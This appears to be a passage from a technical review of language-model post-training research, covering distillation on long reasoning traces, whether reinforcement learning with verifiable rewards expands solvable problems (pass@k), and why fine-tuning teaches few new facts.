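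Their own results also show that new data helps when the number of passes stays the same. They trained Olmo 3 for 16 passes on either 400 or 1,600 solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average score over the three tests was 26.1 with 400 solutions and 35.5 with 1,600. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving until about the fifth pass, even with 2.2 million solutions. A developer with little computing power should therefore repeat a small dataset first, and one with plenty should also collect more problems.

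There is still some disagreement about how much a model can learn from a few hundred examples. With updates fixed at 51,200, Olmo 3 averaged 38.4 after 128 passes through 400 examples and 38.5 after 16 passes through 3,200, so greater variety made almost no difference. Llama 3.2 3B, however, clearly needed variety. This may be because Olmo 3's midtraining had already included written-out reasoning, while the Llama model started at 2.1 percent on the tests that Ding and colleagues used. The amount of repetition that helps also depends on the model. Qwen3 8B's average fell from 37.6 after 16 passes to 30.4 after 128.

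MMLU scores fell with both approaches, though less with repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer letters, so trouble finishing a response can't have caused the drop.

### What a long solution passes on

In supervised fine-tuning, a solution of 5,000 tokens trains the model on 5,000 next-token predictions. For the MATH problem about picking two of Tom's six marbles, three of which are identical yellow ones, a short solution might add one pair of yellows, three pairs with a single yellow and three pairs with none to get 7. A long solution might start with a method that wrongly counts the identical marbles separately, correct the error, and then confirm the 7 in another way. Most of these steps, such as splitting a count into cases and checking for double counting, apply to thousands of other problems.

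Olmo 3 learned about equally well from solutions that ended in wrong answers and solutions that ended in right ones, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't work mainly by storing answers. Kopiczko and colleagues trained the model on only one kind of solution or the other. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 with the wrong-answer solutions and 37.3 with the right-answer ones. On AIME 2025, the scores were 33.3 and 34.2. Both gaps are less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

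Other projects found much the same. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad solutions, and none clearly beat keeping them all. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the mistakes in GPT-3.5's solutions, but this did not improve results in a small trial. Quality may still matter, because a solution with a wrong answer can contain mostly sound steps and often comes from a harder problem. Guha and colleagues did see large differences between sources of problems. The choice of teacher model mattered too. Models trained on QwQ-32B's solutions did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on several of the tests.

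Procedures should also carry over between subjects, and to some extent they do. Guha and colleagues trained their starting model on 31,600 examples from a single subject, with solutions written by QwQ-32B. Coding examples alone raised its average on three math tests from 46.3 to 58.7, and math examples raised its average on two science tests from 29.3 to 53.2. These results make it more plausible that the coding data in Tülu 3 produced some of the math gain that remained when the math data was removed. But math examples lowered the coding average from 17.3 to 10.9, perhaps because the model had learned to end with a short final answer and the coding tests required a program.

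Long solutions also teach a model to do more computation before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so a response with 10,000 tokens involves about fifty times as much computation as one with 200. The model can also use each step it writes in later steps. Guha and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which has an instruction that turns long reasoning on or off. The same weights scored 45.3 on AIME 2025 with reasoning on and 2.0 with it off. On the 500 MATH problems, the scores were 89.0 and 48.8.

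The reasoning switch made almost no difference to scores on LiveCodeBench (68.4 against 67.1). However, more than half of the responses with reasoning supposedly off still opened with the marker that begins reasoning.

Writing longer responses is not enough by itself to solve problems. The Olmo 3 model that made only one pass through its data wrote very long responses and often never reached an answer. In software engineering, as Song and colleagues trained their agent on more trajectories, it resolved more issues while its average number of steps per issue fell from about 115 to 94 and its reasoning fell from 14,800 tokens to 12,700. It seems to have learned to choose better where to look and what to change. The training also did not require the model to predict the output of commands or the contents of opened files, so it practiced taking actions rather than memorizing the software.

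In these trajectories, the teacher models checked their own repairs by writing and running unit tests, and they revised the code when a test failed. The student learned this habit and sometimes overdid it. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, about 20 percent of its attempts ran out of time or steps, often because it kept writing and changing tests without submitting anything. In 24 percent of those unfinished attempts, the software was already fixed.

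In math, the evidence about checking is more indirect. Solutions from reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model that learns to reproduce them also practices checking. Scores based on the final answer can't show how much this helps, because a model gets the same credit whether it calculates correctly the first time or corrects a mistake later.

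## Whether reinforcement learning extends the problems a model can solve

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions can teach a model methods it would never have tried. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on its own attempts, yet scores rise steeply. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 math problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 46.7%, or about nine more problems out of 30. The base model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally, or it may have gained the ability through training.

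### Learning from occasional successes

Most of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (r − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

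Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Suppose 1 attempt in a group of 16 is correct. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct attempt has a large advantage of 3.87, while each wrong one has −0.26. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

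If the model solves a problem in 1.6 percent of attempts, about 22 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 group in 600 will contain a success.

Wang and colleagues continued training on 5,700 hard problems, chosen because the trained model had failed each of them 20 times. The AIME score fell from 46.7 to 41.7. When they added part of a correct solution to the prompts, it rose to 50.4. These changes amount to only one or two problems, but the average over five math tests also fell without the hints, from 65.0 to 63.6, and rose to 67.0 with them.

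Reinforcement learning on one problem also affects how the model answers others, because the same weights produce every answer. When a method earns rewards in training, the model becomes more likely to use it on problems it represents similarly. This could help the model solve problems on which it never earned a reward, but it could also make the model less likely to use methods that other problems need.

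### What pass@k measures

To find out whether a problem was already within reach, researchers let the model try many times and compare pass@k. Drawing exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so they use the same estimator as the coding tests, with a larger number of attempts n, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one.

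Suppose a model gets a problem right in 4 of 256 attempts. Its pass@1 is 4/256, or 1.6 percent. If we draw 64 of those attempts at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) / (256 × 255 × 254 × 253), or 0.31, so pass@64 is about 69 percent.

A model can have a higher pass@k than another at small k and a lower one at large k. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems in 4 of 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 1.6 percent to 30 percent. At 64 attempts, however, the base model leads by 69 percent to 50, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

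### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in nearly everything they tested. For math, they compared five base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR: Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a math-specialized Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 8B. The six math tests ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two coding models and one that solves math problems that include pictures.

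The trained models were well ahead at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Pass@256 may have fallen because training made the model's responses too uniform. To test this, Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k.

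A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was fine-tuned on the stronger model's solutions, scored well above the base model at every k. By this measure, distillation extended what the model could solve, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable.

On easy problems, post-training also made Olmo 3 more reliable without greatly increasing the number it could solve given several attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions of the 7B model on GSM8K. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 56 percent and the final Think model solved 93 percent. With 16 attempts, every version solved between 94 and 97 percent. Nearly all of the 37-point gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve in some attempts.

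### Guessing and longer training

One objection is that a base model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. A weaker model with more varied guesses could therefore score higher when given many attempts at each problem, without being able to solve more problems.

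Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had sound solutions to 5 of the 6 hard problems that they could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, especially for AIME, where guessing matters most. The coding results are better evidence because a guessed program will almost never pass its unit tests. The base models also caught up with the trained models on coding.

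A second objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models can't. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such gains generally appear where the base model solves few problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, but pass@256 kept falling as training went on in their run, so extra steps don't necessarily help.

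Olmo 3.1's AIME score was still rising after 2,300 steps of its long training run, but this doesn't show whether the model learned to solve new problems. The score is an average over single attempts, so it would also rise if the model only became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

The order of training stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved versions along the way, and post-trained each version in several ways. For the version saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2 to 18 percent, and pass@32 also rose substantially. Some runs on these very early versions failed to improve, and the reported figures come from the runs that worked.

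In the usual order, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve only when fine-tuning comes first.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the math models Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base models still overtook them. The results may differ because of the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, and many of the crossings Yue and colleagues saw came at higher k. Bansal and colleagues' small model also had a lot of room to improve at k = 32, unlike the Olmo 3 base model, which already solves about 95 percent of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts.

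The order of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also made little difference to the model's final GSM8K pass@32. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone reached about the same pass@32 as fine-tuning alone or the two stages together. Most of the improvement came from whichever stage was first. However, fine-tuning on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning did.

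On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning from the pretrained model was less effective than fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve it by increasing the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, which raised the starting score but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. They also tried keeping the model at 1 billion parameters and adding 10 billion tokens of pretraining data rich in math and reasoning, which made the gain much larger. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended heavily on the pretraining data.

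### Combining skills the model already has

Natural math problems make it hard to tell what a base model can already do, because its pretraining data are so varied. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by using invented functions. As Qu (2026) describes the design in *Primitives and Paths*, the models first learned individual functions such as f and g without seeing the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute the combination, and what they learned carried over to new settings. This looks like a new skill built from old ones, because a model can know f and g separately without knowing how to chain them.

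Qu ran a similar test with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both F and G. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, gave some of them 100 worked examples of combinations, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The scores are percentages on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each. Scores after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

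| Model | Worked combinations | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 63.3 | 99.1 |

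Without worked examples combining the two operations, the two Qwen models never solved a problem and learned nothing from reinforcement learning, even though they could perform both operations. Gemma went from no successes to solving about half the problems. Qu later found that before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start improving it.

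If failing all 64 attempts at every test problem counts as being unable to do the task, reinforcement learning created the ability in Gemma. It built on a few lucky successes, and the Qwen models, which had none on the test problems, stayed at zero. The rise in pass@64 is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in math, perhaps because their base models already solved many of the test problems, which left fewer for training to add and more for it to lose. Qu's broader framework separates a model's component skills from its ability to produce full solutions.

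### What changes inside the model

Counting successes doesn't show what training changed in a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as the start of a new step. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so they wouldn't match across autoencoders trained separately on different versions of the model. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on 13 versions, from before reinforcement learning to step 600, so that feature 4974, for example, means the same thing in all of them.

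Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, math delimiters, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Those that became less active respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text. About 86 percent of the total increase in feature activity came within the first 50 steps.

Much of what the model learned was to put its answer where the grader looks for it. The reward required a correct answer in a special tag or box, so Du and colleagues also counted correct answers in any form:

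| Version | Correct, in any form | Correct, in the required form | Used the required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps | 30.8% | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Before, with features boosted | 33.3% | 19.2% | 60.0% |

The score tracked by the reward more than tripled, while the share of correct answers in any form rose by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. In one problem about DVDs, the original model reached the correct answer of 7 but left out the tag. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tag.

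For the last row of the table, Du and colleagues took the original model and, without further training, boosted the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. The model then scored about as well as the trained one. Boosting random directions did not have this effect. These results are good evidence that the features cause the change in format.

Longer training had a larger effect. After a further 2,000 steps, 40.8 percent of answers were correct regardless of form, compared with 30.0 percent for the original model, and 98.3 percent of responses used the required form. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest gain in reasoning. The gain may be less certain than that suggests, since the margins of error in their earlier test were about 8 points either way, but it fits the claim in *ProRL* that the length of training matters.

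Another test covered 29 GSM8K problems that a math-specialized Qwen base model got wrong when it chose the most probable token at each step, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. It solved them 23.5 percent of the time on a single random attempt, so they were not at the edge of its ability.

A comparison with prompting suggests that whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8, close to the 76.0 reached with reinforcement learning. On 500 harder problems from MATH, worked examples raised the score from 36.0 to 45.2, compared with 61.4 for reinforcement learning. Prompting could therefore account for 97 percent of the gain on GSM8K but only 36 percent on MATH. Reinforcement learning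 could still have produced the rest of the MATH gain by making the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, since worked examples are only one way to draw out an ability.

### Why coverage grows on some tasks and shrinks on others

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the already post-trained Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 math problems for 200 steps, then gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a range of tests. Most often, especially in math, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

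On a planning task called BoxNet, however, math training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024, the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 tries, from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose even though its pass@1 fell. The training data also mattered, since Qwen's coverage on competitive programming problems moved in opposite directions after training on math alone and after training on math and code.

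To understand these changes, Cheng and colleagues compared the methods that Qwen used before and after training. They collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions and had a language model group the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

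That figure doesn't show that the methods were new, because a method the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Individual cases are better evidence. One coding question asks for occurrences of one pattern near occurrences of another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is much faster on long lists. If the base model had used binary search more than about 17 percent of the time, it would probably have appeared at least once. Training made binary search the usual choice, but the base model surely already knew what it was.

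Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a response has two parts, the choice of a strategy and its execution. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that reinforcement learning drives the model toward the strategies that work on the most similar training problems. The trained model uses those strategies in the same relative proportions as the base model and stops using the rest.

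Suppose the base model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 percent, and training eliminates A while reinforcing B and C equally. C's share then rises from 1 to 3.3 percent. If the model carries out each strategy correctly, pass@64 rises from 47 to 89 percent on a problem that only C can solve, and falls to zero on a problem that only A can solve. Pass@k can therefore rise or fall without the model learning a new strategy, so a rise at large k doesn't by itself prove that training created an ability.

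### Training on math and scores in other subjects

If reinforcement learning mostly favors strategies that work in math, it should do little for scores on a general knowledge test. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) tested transfer with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on more than 50,000 math problems. Scores improved on four other math tests, from GSM8K to AIME, but hardly changed on the coding test HumanEval or on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level subjects. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters.

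The tests outside math were small, with 164 coding problems, 200 science questions and 200 puzzles, so they might not detect a change of a few points. They were large enough, though, to detect gains close in size to those the same training produced in math.

Cheng and colleagues found less consistent transfer. Training on the same math problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tests outside math, so a result from one family of models may not hold for another. Supervised fine-tuning on math solutions lowered scores more widely, particularly Gemma's. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on math lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

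This helps explain why reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 raised math scores without raising PopQA scores much. Rewarding correct math answers doesn't train a model to learn or recall facts such as birthplaces. Reinforcement learning trains recall directly when it rewards correct answers to factual questions.

More computing power makes the math gains larger, at a rate that depends on the size of the model. Tan and colleagues fitted the share of problems failed, L, to the amount of training computation, C, for a model with N billion parameters:

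log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Here E(N) sets each model's starting level, K is the fastest possible rate of improvement, and N₀ is the size at which a model learns at half that rate. One fit for base models gives K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4. With these values, ten times as much computation removes about 10 percent of the remaining failures for a 7B model and 25 percent for a 72B model. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves, which predicted later training better for some training data and test subjects than for others. In both cases, a good fit to single-attempt scores does not show how many of the newly solved problems the base model could have solved with more tries.

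### Frontier mathematics as evidence

Most of these experiments used small open models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. The math models that Yue and colleagues compared had at most 32 billion parameters, and Qu's had fewer than 2 billion. Frontier systems, by contrast, proved open mathematical results in 2026. Those proofs did not exist when the systems were trained, so the systems can't simply have recalled them.

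In other fields, reinforcement learning has taken programs far beyond their starting abilities. Tan and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. It too learned by making its more successful choices more probable, so reweighting a model's own attempts doesn't impose a fixed limit on what it can eventually do. Board games have an advantage, however, because every game ends in a result that the program can learn from, while a model may fail at a hard math problem thousands of times with nothing to distinguish one failure from another.

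The new proofs show what whole training pipelines can achieve, but not how much post-training contributed, because the systems also had more pretraining, better data and far more computation per problem. When a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, a model with a low success rate can still find a proof if it makes enough attempts. If a base model could find a certain proof once in a million attempts, it would need about 3 million attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If reinforcement learning raised the rate to one in a hundred, it would need about 300. The trained system would then prove a theorem that its base model had never proved in practice, although the base model could already have produced the proof. To measure what post-training added, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

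## Why fine-tuning adds few new facts

A model that learns a better method answers many questions better, but a new fact usually helps with only one. Suppose a test draws questions at random from a domain of a million facts about people and places, where knowing one fact doesn't help a model work out another. To raise its accuracy by one percentage point, the model has to learn another 1% of the facts, or 10,000.

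In Tülu 3, about 30,000 persona prompts for precise instruction following raised the IFEval score by 19 points. On a knowledge test covering a domain of a million facts, 30,000 examples that each taught the model a new fact would raise its score by only 3 points. The gain would be 2.1 points if the examples were chosen at random and the model already knew 30 percent of the domain. Both figures assume the model learns every new fact it trains on.

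Real facts are less independent than this. Knowing which country a town is in makes its official language easier to guess, and knowing one law of physics can be enough to answer several MMLU questions. So the arithmetic fits PopQA better than MMLU.

### How many facts fit, and how often a model must see them

Limited storage capacity probably doesn't explain why knowledge scores stay flat. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them from scratch on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person's details were random, so their information content was easy to calculate. A birth city chosen from 200 carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and all the details of one person carry 47.6 bits. The probabilities a model assigns to the correct details then show how many bits it has stored.

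Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. But a million new facts of 7.6 bits each would take up only about 0.05 percent of those 14 billion bits, so they should fit unless pretraining has already filled the model's capacity.

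The number of exposures is a tighter limit. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus can provide many. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a web crawl might present the US capital a million times. Supervised fine-tuning typically makes about two passes through its data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat one, three and five passes as typical in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. A fact that appears in only one example therefore gets just a few exposures, all in the same words.

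The Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 prompts, so two passes through it would provide about 1.9 million exposures if each example stated one fact. At 100 exposures per fact, that would be enough to teach 19,000 facts, or 1.9 points in the domain of a million facts. The true number could be higher, because 100 exposures is the amount of training at which a model filled to capacity stores 1 bit per parameter, and a model with spare capacity may learn a fact from fewer exposures.

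Unrelated text can also reduce how much knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced stored knowledge by only a factor of 1.3. Unrelated text in a fine-tuning mixture might similarly make the facts scattered through it harder to learn, although this experiment covered only pretraining.

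### Why the wording has to vary

A model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it. In a paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person, it answered 41 percent correctly, and when the sentences in each biography were also shuffled, it answered 96.6 percent correctly.

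The model's internal activations help explain the difference. When the model had trained on one biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li could predict a person's employer from the activations at the end of the name only about 2 percent of the time. The prediction became reliable just before the employer appeared in the text, so the model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the activations right after the name were enough to predict nearly all the details.

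In the successful case, fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people taught the model to answer questions in the same format about 50,000 others, using facts it had learned in pretraining. In the unsuccessful case, none of the fine-tuning methods Allen-Zhu and Li tried could make up for how the model had stored the facts, even with a larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times.

Putting questions into pretraining also works. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a companion paper on using stored knowledge, reports that mixing in questions about half of the people gave over 85 percent accuracy on questions about the other half, with only one biography per person.

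Rewording a text is not always enough for a model to learn its facts. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating the same text helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance leveled off and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving through about 40 exposures. But paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and the benefit nearly disappeared when each training update used a large batch of text, although paraphrases still helped models recall individual facts.

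### What happens when a model trains on facts it doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short questions built from Wikidata. To find out which questions the model could already answer correctly, they collected 170 answers to each one, using ten prompts that included sample questions. If none of the answers was correct, they counted the fact as unknown.

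About 36 percent of the facts were unknown to the model, such as that Benedict is in Hubbard County. Another 24 percent were "highly known", meaning the model's most probable answer was correct under all ten prompts. For "maybe known" facts, it was correct under only some of the prompts.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training data peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples had barely reduced that accuracy. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on the outside questions had fallen.

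A simple formula fits the test scores well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of the unknown ones lowers the score by about 4 points.

In another experiment, each dataset contained facts of only one kind. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could not answer them by repeating its training data.

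| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes | Unknown facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.7 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 |

The model trained on unknown facts learned thousands of them but correctly answered only 3.2 percent of the test questions about other unknown facts. Its accuracy also fell 40 points on facts it had previously recalled very well. The "maybe known" examples gave the best overall score, mainly because they improved the model's access to facts it had already stored.

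Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. On a dataset with equal shares of known and unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent. But it answered only 58.7 percent of the test questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36 percent. A recall test that counts only correct answers would record this as a loss of knowledge.

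### Whether new facts have to displace old ones

Later experiments on other models confirmed that learning new facts during fine-tuning makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew, but they also showed that most of this loss can be avoided. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. The models learned the question format in the first one or two passes over the data. As they then learned the new facts, their accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points.

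Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only some of the weights. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. The table gives the results for the smallest Qwen model.

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts in training data | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
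| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All layers, known facts only | not tested | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost no facts, so a model can learn a task without learning the facts in its examples. Fine-tuning can still teach thousands of new facts if the training data repeat them enough, as the first row shows.

Self-distillation let the model learn new facts without losing many old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the model on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on other known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

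Kaplan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on new facts causes forgetting because the new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece made a model give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan, while learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" did not. Even a million new facts about such random codes caused almost no forgetting. The names should make little difference if models were running out of space, or just learning to answer without having the relevant facts.

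The similarity may come partly from wording, since invented city names also look like real ones. Dang and colleagues found that the damage spread mainly between questions that share words. Gekhman and colleagues had found little harm until late in training, but Dang and colleagues found severe harm after the default three passes through the data when every fact of one type was new. For example, when all the universities in the training data were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the data greatly reduced the harm.

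Ordinary fine-tuning data also contain facts that the base model can't consistently recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims in 3,468 human-written conversations against what the base model Qwen3 4B could recall. It could consistently recall 79 percent of them. They then removed the other claims and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten responses. In its biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36 to 56 percent.

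The model became more accurate mainly by answering less. It refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Its unsupported claims, calculated from the same percentages, fell from about 9,000 to 2,000.

Removing unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning data makes a model more truthful, but it can't raise the number of facts the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta chose instruction data for Llama 3 to match what the model had learned in pretraining. Knowledge scores therefore stay flat partly because developers choose data that doesn't teach new facts.

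### Using a newly learned fact

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can both repeat and use new facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B's pretraining data. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). They also wrote a multihop question that combines the event with an older fact, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

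The base model was compared with a version already fine-tuned for multihop reasoning on about 2,700 examples unrelated to the new events. The scores are percentages.

| How the model got the facts | Direct, base | Direct, reasoning-trained | Multihop, base | Multihop, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Training on descriptions of the events | 35 | 34 | 16 | 39 |
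| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
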